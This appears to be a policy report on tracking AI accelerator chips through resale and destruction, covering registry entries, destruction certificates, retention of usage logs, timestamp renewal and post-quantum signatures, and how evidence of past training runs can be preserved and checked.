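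Before paying, the buyer should look up the chips' serial numbers in the registry. The lookup could show whether each chip is registered to the seller, registered to someone else, reported missing, or unknown, without revealing anyone's name. After delivery, the buyer should send the registry a signed reading from each chip, as in an ordinary handover, and keep the invoice and a record of the seller's identity for as long as it owns the chips. It should not alter or delete the old log entries, even if it can't read them.

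In return, the buyer shouldn't have to explain anything the chip did before that first reading. Shavit's rule that the current owner must account for every snapshot would punish honest buyers for coming forward, so many would keep quiet. But the protection should depend on the lookup, because a company that bought 1,000 chips listed as missing, or never checked whether they were, has a weak claim to good faith.

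The registry would then open a new starting entry with the date, the reading and the new owner. The entry should also show the gap in the record. For the 1,000 chips sold in 2033, it might state that the last confirmed owner acquired them in January 2031 and that their history is unconfirmed from then until January 2035. The old seal and the old owner's name have to stay on file. If a new entry erased them, an owner could hide the chips' history by selling them to a friendly company that registers them as new arrivals.

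Any new registry will need an amnesty at the start, because the accelerators already in use have no registered history. Owners could have, say, six months to register their accelerators without a penalty for not reporting them earlier. The amnesty should cover only the failure to report. It shouldn't excuse an illegal export or prevent inspectors from using the logs.

Smugglers would mostly ignore an amnesty for late reports, since registering a chip in Shanghai would reveal where it was. The amnesty would mainly help correct careless entries. If it cut the error rate from 5 percent to 1 percent, false alarms in 229 inspections would fall from about 11 to about two. Repeating it every few years would be a mistake, because owners would learn to wait for the next one. After the first window closes, a small, fixed charge for late reports would work better, provided it is less than the penalty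 for being caught.

Smuggling calls for a different incentive. CNAS estimated that smugglers in three reported cases probably made $140 million, more than twice what the Bureau spent on export enforcement in a year. CNAS suggested paying whistleblowers, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does. The Commission gives them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected because of their information. Shippers, brokers and technicians often know about sales missing from the registry, and a share of a $200 million fine would give them a good reason to report those sales.

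## Decommissioning and destruction

When inspectors ask for a chip that the owner can't produce, the owner may say it scrapped the chip. "Scrapped" can mean four different things, and the chip could still run after three of them.

| Ending | What happened | Could the chip run again? |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off | The owner stopped using the chip and may have put it in storage | Yes, immediately |
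| Removed from the books | The owner stopped listing the chip as an asset | Yes, and it may never have stopped running |
| Failed | The chip no longer works in the owner's machines | Sometimes, after a repair |
| Physically destroyed | Someone broke up the chip itself | No |

An apparently failed chip is the easiest to misjudge, because a broken power component or connector can make the whole circuit board look dead while the chip still works. Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) describes independent repair shops in China that salvage working parts from the dead boards of export-restricted GPUs. Some of the rebuilt cards have more memory than Nvidia's versions. Gamers Nexus also interviewed someone in the United States who bought video cards, stripped them and shipped only the GPUs to Chinese companies, in violation of export law. These interviews show that salvage happens,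 but they don't establish how often.

A count of the boards that buyer left behind would have found none missing, even though chips had been removed from them. A registry should therefore close a chip's entry only when the chip itself has been destroyed, and should identify the chip by its built-in serial number and device identity key. Salvaging a chip separates it from the label on the board, and also from its usage log if the manufacturer put the log's memory elsewhere on the board.

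### How data centers dispose of hardware

Some operators wipe or shred old equipment on their own premises so that no readable data leaves the building. Others hire IT asset disposition firms, which collect the machines, erase them, and resell or recycle the hardware. Linda Li, an executive at the parent company of one such firm, Re-Teck, told Resource Recycling (2026) that the first real wave of GPU-dense servers would probably reach disposal firms between 2026 and 2029. She expected operators to retire them in stages.

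Li called shredding electronics "a last resort". Re-Teck prefers to take servers apart, test and grade the components, and find new uses for them, because a rack of AI servers contains many valuable parts. Its customers increasingly want tracking by serial number, which would also help a chip registry.

Decommissioning can destroy the evidence needed to investigate an old training run. The drives contain the company's secrets, so they are the parts most likely to be shredded, and the supporting files may be destroyed with them. The accelerators have resale value and hold few secrets, so the owner sells them.

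*Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the main American guidance on erasing data. NIST revised it in September 2025 for the first time since 2014. The new version concentrates on how an organization should run its erasure program. For most techniques, NIST refers readers to the engineering standard IEEE 2883, to National Security Agency specifications, or to a standard the organization has approved itself. Recyclers can seek certification under R2v3, which requires them to keep checking that their erasure works.

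All of these rules are about data. None of them requires an owner to prove that a processor can no longer compute.

### What a certificate proves

After erasing or destroying a device, the owner or contractor usually issues a certificate. Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend that it list the manufacturer, model and serial number, the method and tool, how the result was verified, and the name and signature of the person responsible. US rules usually don't require a certificate by that name, according to *Certificate of Data Destruction*, a guide from Phonecheck, which sells erasure software.

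A certificate of this kind is a signed statement that someone carried out a process on a particular device. It doesn't prove that the process worked. A device with a "certificate of data destruction" may also still work perfectly. Phonecheck points out that a certificate recording a purge, which removes the data but can leave the device reusable, also shows that the device survived to be sold.

Some certificates don't identify individual devices. The server maker HPE requires its recyclers to provide certificates that describe the materials and weight of each shipment. Removing the accelerators from a truckload of servers would barely change its weight.

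Certificates also cannot show that every chip is accounted for. If a company retires 2,000 chips and has valid certificates for 1,900, the other 100 remain unaccounted for. In the July 2025 draft of the NIST guidance, Chandramouli and Hibbard likewise write that unless an organization also tracks each storage device from its arrival, the certificates show only that it sanitized the particular devices they cover.

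Morgan Stanley lost track of its drives even though it had a contract that called for certificates of destruction. The bank hired a moving company with no experience of destroying data to decommission thousands of drives and servers, and in 2022 it agreed to pay a $35 million penalty, according to the US securities regulator (SEC, 2022). One project covered 4,900 devices, including about 1,000 hard drives (Resource Recycling, 2022).

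The moving company passed devices to another firm, AnythingIT, which sold them. AnythingIT had issued certificates of indemnification, which stated only that it had taken possession of the devices and accepted the risk of loss. The moving company emailed these to Morgan Stanley and called them certificates of destruction, according to Resource Recycling. Morgan Stanley didn't review them. In June 2021 it bought back 14 of the drives, which still worked and still held customer data. Sophos' *Morgan Stanley fined millions for selling off devices full of customer PII* quotes the SEC's finding that most of the drives from the 2016 project "remain missing".

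A chip registry could have rejected those certificates automatically if it had required a final signed reading from every chip before recording the chip as destroyed.

### Erasing the data without losing the log

An owner who erases everything on a chip before disposal protects its secrets but may also destroy the usage log. The risk depends on which of NIST's three methods the owner uses:

- Clearing overwrites or resets the storage that a user can reach through the normal interface. It would probably leave a log in memory that only the firmware can write to.
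- Purging makes the data unrecoverable even in an advanced laboratory, usually without ruining the device. It could erase the log.
- Destroying makes the data unrecoverable and the device unusable. The log goes with it.

Careful owners will often want more than clearing. HOBI's *The AI Hardware Refresh Wave* warns that AI hardware can contain data in its firmware, which standard erasure procedures don't cover.

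The July 2025 draft of the erasure guidance advises owners to check their record-keeping duties before erasing anything, and makes a records officer responsible for warning them about records they must preserve. This would prevent most of the conflict between erasing a chip's data and keeping its usage log, but the advice was written with federal records in mind. A private AI company that followed it today would find no duty to keep the log, so a law would have to create one.

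Under such a duty, an owner could meet both requirements by working in this order, which is inferred from the guidance and from Shavit's log design.

1. List the records to keep, and copy any supporting files from the drives to their custodian before anyone wipes or shreds the drives.
2. Power up each chip, take a final signed reading and copy out the encrypted log.
3. Wait for the registry to verify the signature and for the log's custodian to confirm that its copy matches the reading.
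4. Erase the owner's data from the chip and the drives, but leave the chip's identity key in place.
5. Have the chip sign a new random number in front of a witness, then destroy it immediately.
6. Send the closing entry to the registry.

The second signature, in step 5, prevents the owner from swapping in a different chip after the final reading. An owner who decides to sell the chip instead can skip the last two steps and follow the ordinary handover procedure, which leaves the log on the chip.

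The logs are small enough to copy easily. At Shavit's logging rate, nine years of hashes from all 10,000 chips in the example fleet would total about 105 megabytes.

Step 4 can take a fraction of a second if the chip encrypts what it stores. In cryptographic erasure, the owner destroys the encryption key and leaves the encrypted data in place. But if the log and the owner's data share a key, destroying it makes both unreadable. The NIST draft describes storage devices that use different keys for different partitions, and a chipmaker could likewise give the log its own key. The draft also warns against relying on cryptographic erasure when a copy of the key may exist elsewhere, so a registry should hold a spare key only for the log.

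A chip that won't start can't complete step 2, so the registry has to rely on the last reading it received. If owners send copies of their logs once a year, at most about 37 uncopied hashes are lost when a chip fails. If nobody has copied the log since the sale in January 2031, about 183 are lost when the chip fails in January 2036.

### The closing entry

The closing entry is the last item in a chip's ownership record and should also include the location of the usage records so an inspector can find them. No existing proposal fully specifies its contents. The fields below combine NIST's certificate with the information needed for a usage log.

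| Field | What to record | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identity | Built-in serial number and public key | The board's label doesn't identify the chip |
| Date and place | When and where the destruction happened | The registry can reject anything the chip appears to sign later |
| Method | What someone did to the chip itself | "Recycled" could mean resold |
| Witness | Name, employer and signature | The owner may benefit from a false entry |
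| Final log reading | Lifetime total and last seal, or the date of the last good reading if the chip was dead | Nobody can read the chip again |
| Earlier records | Who holds the log copy, its key and the supporting files | An inspector may need them after the chip is gone |

The last two fields are the main additions to NIST's list. The draft lets an organization record where it keeps backups but does not require it. Recording the location should be compulsory for a chip's usage records, because otherwise the files may survive without any inspector knowing whom to ask for them.

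Federal security guidance, as summarized by DT Asia (2021), recommends that two people carry out a wipe together, to guard against errors and false claims, and that organizations rotate the job to make collusion harder. For chips, at least one of the two should work for neither the owner nor the disposal firm. Their most important task is to match each chip to its serial number before destruction, since nobody can do so from the fragments.

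A skilled attacker might recover the identity key from a poorly destroyed chip and use it to forge statements. If the registry has recorded the date of destruction, it can reject any new signature made with that key.

### What proposals say about losses

If one owner reports that many chips are lost or destroyed beyond recognition, Shavit's design lets the inspectors or an international group investigate whether the owner is lying. Shavit expected this to be rare and didn't say how many chips should trigger an investigation or what would settle it.

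In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty with a much stricter rule. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans, and they accept that governments don't yet have the political will for their agreement.

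Under the draft, any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility that is open to inspection. Governments would have 120 days to move the chips there and submit a register of their locations, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. They would update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval from an international technical body.

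Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, broken, surplus and retired chips would still count as working until the oversight body had certified their destruction. Owners would need oversight to destroy chips and permission to salvage or resell parts. The proposal leaves the approved methods of destruction and the contents of the certificate to a future annex.

Counting a dead chip as a working one closes a gap in Shavit's approach. At a failure rate of 5 percent a year, the owner of the example fleet would have 8,145 chips left in 2031. If inspectors expect that rate to continue, about 407 reported failures over the next year will look normal. If the true rate is 0.82 percent, only about 67 chips will fail, and the owner can hide the other 340 without reporting a large loss. At H100 speeds, those 340 chips could complete a run of about 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a year. Under the draft treaty,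 the owner would have to present all 407 chips it reported as failed for destruction.

The ban on salvage also deals with the repair shops, but it would cost the disposal industry much of its income. A narrower rule could let recyclers reuse fans, power supplies and memory freely, and require a closing entry only for the accelerator. The technical body could permit this under the draft as written.

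### A claim that 2,000 chips burned

Suppose the company that bought the example fleet in 2031 reports in June 2033 that a fire has destroyed 2,000 of its chips, in 250 servers of eight chips each. The chips may have burned by accident, but the owner may also have moved them to a hidden site before the fire or burned them deliberately to destroy their logs. Inspectors have reason to find out which happened, because 2,000 chips running at H100 speeds could perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about 58 days.

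Silicon melts at about 1,414°C, hotter than most building fires get, so if the chips burned, inspectors should find most of the silicon in the debris as cracked and blackened chips. They could check a random sample of the servers. If the owner had removed the chips from 25 of the 250 servers before the fire, checking 22 at random would give about a 90 percent chance of finding an empty one.

Decoys are a harder problem. The owner could fill all the servers with used V100s, which sell for about $60 each, for $120,000. Inspectors would therefore have to identify the model of the chips as well as count them, and a burned chip can't produce a cryptographic signature to prove its identity. Records from before the fire would help. Two thousand H100s can draw about 1.4 megawatts, so if the owner had removed them a month earlier, the building's power use should have dropped then. Data from a monitoring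 service could show whether all the chips stopped reporting when the fire began. The insurer will probably send its own investigator, who has a financial reason to doubt the claim.

None of these checks would catch an owner who burned the real chips to destroy the logs. The fire would do little damage to the evidence of the 2027 training run, since the 2,000 chips hold only about 18,000 of its 92,000 hashes. But if the owner had used only these chips for a forbidden run in spring 2033, the fire would destroy all the on-chip evidence of that run.

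The only good protection is to copy the logs to an outside custodian before anything happens to the chips. Copying them every 90 days wouldn't be enough, because an owner could complete the 58-day run and start the fire between two copies. With copies every 30 days, at least one would be made 28 days or more into the run, giving the custodian about 5,600 of the run's hashes.

After the fire, Shavit's proposal would lead to an investigation, but it has no rule for one that is inconclusive. Under the draft treaty, the chips would remain on the register as working chips because nobody had supervised their destruction. The article on chip consolidation makes no provision for accidents. An honest owner who cleared the site too early might never get its 2,000 chips off the register, so owners would need a clear instruction to leave the debris alone until inspectors had seen it.

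A registry could avoid both problems by recording how strong the evidence is for each chip's fate. It could list a chip as destroyed before a witness, destroyed according to an examination of the remains, or reported lost. If inspectors found the remains of only 1,700 chips, the other 300 would stay in the owner's name as reported lost, and the registry would keep checking for signatures from all 2,000. A new signature from any of them would be strong evidence that the owner had lied, unless someone had stolen the chip's key.

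## What must survive for an old record to be checked

Suppose that in 2042 an inspector finds a registry entry containing a hash that one of the example fleet's chips logged in April 2027. The last of those chips was scrapped in 2036. The hash is useful only if the inspector can confirm that the chip signed it, obtain the file it came from, and test whether the training run the owner described really produced that file. Each step requires different material, which someone must have kept.

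### Checking a signature after the chip is gone

A chip's private key disappears with the chip, but checking a signature takes only the public key. The inspector also needs proof that the key belonged to that chip. This is normally a certificate, in which the manufacturer vouches for the key and links it to a serial number. Certificates expire, and a manufacturer can revoke one if the key leaks. An inspector in 2042 needs to know whether the certificate was valid in April 2027, which may be hard to find out by then. A participant in the OpenSSL mailing list thread *What does 'openssl ts -verify' verify exactly?* points out that checking an old certificate requires a revocation list from when it was still valid, and that issuers have no duty to keep listing a certificate after it expires. Somebody therefore has to save the 2027 list with the records.

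The inspector also needs a trustworthy date for each entry, especially after a resale, because the buyer receives the chip with its private key inside. Shavit accepts that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can undermine its signing mechanism. A buyer who extracted the key in 2034 could sign fake entries dated 2027 and make the seller look guilty. A guilty seller could also claim that genuine entries were the buyer's forgeries.

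Timestamps prevent both. *Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, 2001), an internet standard also known as RFC 3161, describes a method in which the owner sends a hash of the signed record to a time-stamping authority, a third party that both sides trust. The authority adds the date and time, signs the result and sends it back without seeing the record, so an entry timestamped in April 2027 can't have been forged in 2034.

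A timestamp shows only that something existed by a certain date. If the fleet's hashes stay on the chips until the sale, a timestamp from January 2031 can't show whether the chips made them in 2027 or in 2030. Owners should therefore have each entry timestamped within weeks of its creation. The firmware could also include in each entry a random number that the registry had just published, to show that the entry is no older than its stated date.

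Timestamping the entries takes very little work if the owner combines them in a hash tree. At Shavit's logging rate, the whole fleet produces about 30,000 hashes a month, and a single timestamp on the top hash of the tree covers all of them. Proving that one entry was in the tree takes at most 15 other hashes, or 480 bytes.

### Renewing the timestamp

A timestamp is itself a signature, so it ages too. Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch (2007), in *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)*, also known as RFC 4998, deal with signed data that an archive must keep for 30 years or more. Their solution is to timestamp the old timestamp again before anyone can forge it:

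T<sub>1</sub> = Sign<sub>A</sub>(root hash, April 2027)

T<sub>2</sub> = Sign<sub>B</sub>(H(T<sub>1</sub>), June 2030)

Here A is the signature method in use in 2027, B is a newer one, and H is a hash function. Suppose that by 2042 anyone can forge signatures made with method A. The inspector checks T<sub>2</sub>, which shows that T<sub>1</sub> already existed in June 2030. Nobody could have forged T<sub>1</sub> then, so its date is still good evidence. When method B weakens, the archive adds T<sub>3</sub>.

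A missed renewal can't be made up once forgers can break method A, because a new timestamp would then prove only that T<sub>1</sub> existed on a date when it might already have been fake. The seller in the example goes bankrupt in 2032 and can't renew timestamps after that, so a registry is better suited to renewing them. A registry could renew the timestamps for every company's records at once by putting them all in one tree.

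Gondrom and colleagues let an archive store certificates and revocation lists in the same evidence record, but warn that no timestamp protects them there. The registry should therefore put the 2027 certificates and revocation list into the tree as well.

A simpler option for governments that distrust each other's signatures is for each to check the chips' signatures when the records arrive and keep its own copy of the monthly root hash. Twelve root hashes a year take up 384 bytes. If two rival governments hold the same root hash for April 2027, neither can later deny that hash, even if every signature method of the 2020s has failed.

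### The US timetable for retiring signature methods

Most digital signatures today use RSA or elliptic curves. RSA is secure because large numbers are hard to factor into primes, and elliptic-curve methods depend on a related problem. A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems with Shor's algorithm. Nobody has built one yet, but *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) reports that Microsoft has warned one could appear within five years.

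In October 2026, NIST set out its final timetable for replacing these methods in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). The timetable deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve methods at every approved key size after 2030, so agencies may keep using them only at their own risk (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026). It disallows them after 2035, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026).

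Executive Order 14412, published in June (Federal Register, 2026), sets an earlier deadline of the end of 2031 for the most important civilian federal systems to use post-quantum signatures, which are designed to resist quantum computers. The order also calls for a proposed rule that would require certain federal contractors to meet NIST's standards, including the post-quantum ones, by the end of 2030.

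The example fleet's life happens to match these dates closely:

| Date | Signature methods | Example fleet |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | RSA and elliptic curves approved | Enters service |
| January 2031 | Both now deprecated | Sold, with a final signed reading |
| End of 2031 | Important federal systems must have switched | In the buyer's hands |
| 2036 | Both now disallowed | Last chip signs its closing entry |

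The timetable doesn't bind private chip owners. But if the Commerce Department ran the registry, NIST's standards would apply to it, and by 2036 it would be receiving closing entries signed with methods it was no longer allowed to use. The chips may not be able to switch to the new methods. Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2024) note in their draft of the timetable that manufacturers must upgrade or redesign security hardware to support them. An accelerator designed in 2025 with a fixed elliptic-curve circuit would keep that circuit until the chip was scrapped.

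Records from before 2031 can remain usable into the 2040s if someone gives them a post-quantum timestamp in time. Given Microsoft's warning, 2030 is a safer target than 2035. For later records from the same chips, the registry could have the host server add a post-quantum signature alongside the chip's own. That would protect the record from later tampering, but it wouldn't show that the chip had produced it.

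Post-quantum signatures are also larger. Regenscheid (2026), in slides for NIST, lists 384 bytes for an RSA signature of a common size and 2,420 to 4,595 bytes for ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum method. If a chip signed each 32-byte hash separately with ML-DSA, the signatures would take up at least 75 times the space of the hashes. Signing one seal that covers many entries would be more sensible.

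### Two breaks in 2026

The public record for factoring an RSA challenge number stood at 829 bits from 2020 until September 2026, when it was broken twice. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that Eric Lu of Cognition reached 862 bits on September 3 with the company's Devin agent, and that Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits on September 19 with the AI model Claude. The agents adapted open-source software to GPUs and ran it on idle machines, without a quantum computer.

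The work needed to factor a number N with the best published method for ordinary computers grows roughly as:

exp(1.92 · (ln N)<sup>1/3</sup> · (ln ln N)<sup>2/3</sup>)

By this estimate, a 1024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one. PostQuantum.com also reports Weis's view that many organizations with data-center GPU fleets could now break 1024-bit keys. A 2048-bit key, the shortest RSA key that NIST still approves, would take more than 30 billion times as much work as the 896-bit number. The 896-bit result therefore doesn't threaten properly signed records from 2027, but it does show that short keys become breakable if they are left in place. An example in the 2007 archiving standard lists 1024-bit RSA as valid only until 2008, but such keys were still in use in 2026.

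The other break was of a newer method, HAWK, a candidate for a US post-quantum signature standard that had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on July 28, 2026, describes an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model working with one researcher, found it in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000 in usage. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after publication, according to PostQuantum.com.

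Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no existing records depended on it. But if a manufacturer had built it into an accelerator as the only signature method, every log from that model would have come into doubt. For records that must last 15 years or more, post-quantum signatures need a backup as well. The registry could sign each timestamp with two methods that depend on different mathematics, such as ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, an approved method whose security depends only on hash functions.

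Hash functions are likely to last longest. In the 2024 draft, Moody and colleagues do not expect quantum computers to make it necessary to replace the approved ones. If someone later discovered how to create two files with the same hash, the 2027 entries wouldn't be endangered, because the owner would have had to use that method before the chip logged the snapshot. The entries would be in danger if someone found a way to construct a file that matches an existing hash, which is much harder.

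If breaking the hash function ever looked possible, someone would have to hash the original files again with a new function and timestamp the results while the old one was still sound. Gondrom and colleagues call this hash-tree renewal. Unlike an ordinary renewal, it requires the files themselves, so a registry that holds only hashes couldn't do it.

Old encryption could also fail, exposing the seller's secrets. Under the custody rule suggested earlier, the fleet's buyer keeps an encrypted copy of the seller's detailed log, and the registry holds the key. If the seller sent that key to the registry under RSA encryption, an eavesdropper could save the message and decrypt it once quantum computers were available. Coker reports that NIST tells agencies to adopt post-quantum key exchange first for data that must stay secret for a long time, and detailed chip logs are that kind of data.

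### The files behind the hashes

A chip that logs one snapshot every ten days on average produces about 183 hashes in five years. At 32 bytes each, the hashes take up less than 6 kilobytes. If each snapshot filled the 80 gigabytes of memory on an H100, storing the snapshots themselves would take about 14.6 terabytes per chip.

| What someone keeps | Per chip | Whole fleet of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
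| Hashes from five years | 6 kilobytes | 59 megabytes |
| Hashes plus an ML-DSA signature on each | 450 kilobytes | 4.5 gigabytes |
| Snapshots from the 92-day run only | 740 gigabytes | 7.4 petabytes |
| Snapshots from five years | 14.6 terabytes | 146 petabytes |

Storing 146 petabytes would take about 4,900 hard drives of 30 terabytes each, and the custodian would have to copy everything to new drives several times before the 2040s. Both figures are upper limits, because Shavit's firmware copies only the part of memory that holds the weights. If the weights took up a tenth of the memory, the total would be 14.6 petabytes.

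The training transcript takes additional storage. A full checkpoint must include the optimizer's state as well as the weights, and Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps two extra numbers for every weight. At four bytes per number, each checkpoint of a model with a trillion weights takes 12 terabytes. Saving one a day for 92 days takes 1.1 petabytes.

The snapshots themselves need to be kept, because regenerating them from the checkpoints for an inspector usually won't work. A rerun gives slightly different weights, so their hash won't match the logged one, and Shavit's tolerance ε can't be applied to hashes.

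Without the file it was computed from, a hash shows little more than that a chip logged something at a certain time. Even with the file, an inspector has to know which part of memory held the weights, which varies between training programs. Shavit suggests that chips log the claimed memory regions and the compiled code they were running. Inspectors would later compare the compiled code with the source code, so the code has to survive too.

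Inspectors could greatly reduce the storage needed by choosing a random sample. Once the run's 92,000 hashes had a timestamp, the inspectors could pick 100 of them, check that the owner still had the matching snapshots, and let it delete the rest. The sample would take up at most 8 terabytes. If the owner couldn't produce genuine files for 5 percent of the hashes, a sample of 100 would have a 99.4 percent chance of including at least one of those hashes. Deleting the other snapshots wouldn't damage the proof, because the remaining files could still be checked against the hash tree. The inspectors must choose the sample after the timestamp, or the owner could prepare only the files it knew they would check.

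One file, the finished model, probably won't need a custodian, because it may still be in circulation in 2042, long after the seller's disks are gone. If the chips had logged a 32-byte hash of the final weights in a standard format at the end of the run, an inspector could hash the circulating copy and compare the two. A match would tie the model to the fleet. Further training or compression would change the hash, so the check would identify only exact copies, and a mismatch would be inconclusive.

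### Re-running old training on newer chips

Even a complete set of matching files doesn't prove the transcript is genuine, because the owner may have invented the training data or settings. Shavit proposes rerunning short stretches of the training to check, which by 2042 will probably mean using different chips.

Different types of chip get different results because computers round, and the order in which a chip adds numbers can change the rounded result. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in AI training, the next two numbers after 256 are 258 and 260. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which the chip rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. If the chip adds the two 1s first, it gets 258. Training involves enormous numbers of such sums. Each type of chip divides them among its circuits differently, and the software may also choose a different method for each type. Every training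 step starts from the weights the last one produced, so the small differences build up.

Inspectors could allow for this by raising ε, but a larger tolerance makes it easier for a cheating owner to pass off a false transcript. Shorter stretches would leave less time for the differences to grow, but they require more checkpoints. Saving one every hour instead of every day would increase the storage needed from 1.1 petabytes to about 26.

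Some researchers have made different chips produce identical results. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024), the trainer computes at higher precision than necessary and rounds the results at intermediate steps, which removes most of the small differences. A value close to a rounding boundary could still round up on one chip and down on another, so the trainer records the direction and the checker follows that record. This method gave identical results on three models of Nvidia GPU, for an image model with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million. *Verde* (Arun and colleagues, 2025) instead makes every chip perform the operations in the same order.

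Both methods have to be in place during the original training, so an inspector in 2042 can't add them to a run from 2027. They also slow training down, and a model with a trillion weights is more than 8,000 times the size of the larger model that Srivastava and colleagues tested. But if the methods worked at that scale, owners could delete the snapshots, because a rerun would reproduce them exactly.

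Exact agreement would not stop every kind of cheating. The unsolved problems that Baker and colleagues list include tests to detect code and data designed to fool a partial rerun, and the small, jointly secured clusters where the reruns would take place. Shavit expected it to be difficult to keep such clusters compatible with the original hardware, and suggested instead asking the owner for extra checkpoints within a stretch of training. The owner would compute these in its own data center, which it couldn't do after selling the chips or going out of business.

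One solution is to keep some of the old chips. A 12-terabyte checkpoint needs the memory of at least 150 H100s, so a practical cluster might have 256. That cluster would take about 39 hours to rerun one hour of training from the fleet of 10,000. If 5 percent of the chips failed each year, an archive would need to buy about 410 at the 2031 sale to have 256 working in 2040. It would also need working servers, network equipment and the software of 2027. Even then the results would not match exactly, because 256 chips divide up the sums differently from 10,000.

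Because one H100 can stand in for another, a public laboratory could keep one archive of each chip model, so that owners wouldn't need their own. A much smaller archive might be enough if the laboratory used it to test software that imitates the old chip's rounding on new hardware. A few dozen chips could check individual operations, though not a whole training step of a trillion-weight model.

The laboratory should also rerun sample stretches on both old and new chips while it has plenty of each, and publish how much the results usually differ. An inspector in 2042 would then know what tolerance to use. This would be easiest for the example fleet's generation before 2036, while owners are still scrapping working chips.

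Inspectors can avoid much of the problem by rerunning a sample in 2027, soon after the training ends, and storing a signed, timestamped report of what they found. A later inspector would only need to check the report and trust the people who wrote it. But the report would cover only the questions people thought to ask in 2027. If someone wants to know in 2042 whether the training data contained a particular set of virus sequences, the data must have survived, along with a hash showing it is the same data the inspectors tested.

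## Whether the records should outlive the chip

A law on usage records has to specify when custodians may delete them. It could allow deletion a fixed time after the use, at the end of the chip's life, a fixed time after that, or never. Existing laws offer examples of each, though most cover records that people keep for other reasons.

### Four end dates

The simplest option is to count the retention period from the date of the recorded use. The five-year US rule for export records works roughly this way. So do nuclear safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. A comprehensive safeguards agreement requires a country to keep its records for only five years, according to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992).

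With a five-year limit, the records of the example fleet's training run would expire between March and May 2032, little more than a year after the sale. An inspector who became suspicious in 2035 might find that every custodian had lawfully deleted them. But everyone would know the expiry dates in advance, and no sale or breakdown could change them.

The EU's battery regulation instead ties the record to the life of the object, giving each electric-vehicle battery a digital passport. Arianee's *Do Recycled Batteries Need a Battery Passport?* quotes Article 77(8): "A battery passport shall cease to exist after the battery has been recycled." A battery that gets a second life receives a new passport linked to the old one. Ending the passport at recycling suits a record that mainly helps people handle the battery, since nobody needs to handle it afterward. A chip's usage log is different because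 it is mainly evidence about a model and the company that trained it.

If owners could delete a chip's records once the chip stopped working, and 5 percent of the chips failed each year, about 18.5 percent of the run's chip records could be gone before the January 2031 sale, and 37 percent by January 2036. An owner could also scrap working chips to delete their records sooner. Hiding a run this way would be expensive in 2028 but would get cheaper as the chips aged. In January 2035, someone could buy and shred the 6,600 or so chips still working for about $400,000, assuming the $60 each that an eight-year-old V100 fetched in 2026.

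Medical-device rules sometimes base how long records must be kept on the device's expected life, as estimated by the manufacturer. ISO 13485, the quality standard that US device rules now incorporate, requires manufacturers to keep records for at least that long and at least two years after a device's release. Under a similar rule for chips, if a chipmaker estimated a life of six years, custodians could delete the example fleet's records in January 2033, while most of the chips were still running.

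European aviation rules require aircraft owners to keep some usage records after a part is retired. Some parts, such as turbine disks, must come out of service after a set number of hours or flights. Under Part M of Regulation (EU) No 1321/2014, the owner must keep the record of such a part's total time in service for at least 12 months after permanently withdrawing it. Twelve months would often be too short for a chip. If a chip failed in June 2028, its records of the 2027 run could be deleted in June 2029, almost three years earlier than under the simple five-year limit.

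The US National Archives permanently keeps federal records of lasting value, and a government registry could do the same with some chip entries. Requiring a company to keep records forever would be harder, because the company may close. European data protection law also generally bars organizations from keeping personal data longer than they need it, and training data often contains personal data.

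| End date | Existing example | When evidence of the 2027 run expires |
|---|---|---|
| Five years after use | Nuclear safeguards records | March to May 2032 |
| End of the chip's life | EU battery passport | Gradually from 2027, the last in 2036 |
| 12 months after the chip's life | European records for life-limited aircraft parts | Gradually from 2028, the last in 2037 |
| Ten years after the chip's life | None of the above; shown for comparison | Gradually from 2037, the last in 2046 |
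| Never | US National Archives | Never |

If the retention period depends on the life of each chip, the records of one training run will expire on thousands of different dates. The battery regulation avoids this problem for technical documentation, which manufacturers must keep for ten years after the last battery of a model goes on the market (consolidated text on EUR-Lex, 2025). A chip law could likewise start the period for a whole group of records on one date, such as the end of the year in which the chips were used. If the period were long enough, the records could outlive the chips without anyone having to establish when each chip reached the end of its life.

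### The case for a longer period

The argument that usage records should outlive the chip depends on four claims:

- A trained model lasts longer than the chips that trained it.
- Some breaches come to light late.
- No other evidence can replace the records.
- Keeping the records costs little.

The claim about models is the easiest to defend. Shavit points out that people can copy a model's weights undetectably and run the model on consumer graphics cards. Scrapping the fleet in 2036 would therefore not affect the model it trained. Because copying is undetectable, nobody would know when the last copy of the model had disappeared, so record-keeping couldn't end on that otherwise natural date.

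However, a model can stop mattering while it still exists. Baker and colleagues expect any fixed limit on AI capabilities to become easier to break as chips improve and training methods become more efficient. They doubt that verification can prevent violations indefinitely. They would instead use it to oversee models at or near the frontier, so that governments have time to prepare defenses before the same capabilities spread.

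Suppose better methods cut the computation needed to match the fleet's model by a factor of three each year, a rate chosen only for illustration. The 2027 run took about 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Eight years later, matching that model would take about 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup>, which a single H100 running at full speed could perform in under five months. By then, knowing who trained the original would do little to stop others from having a similar model.

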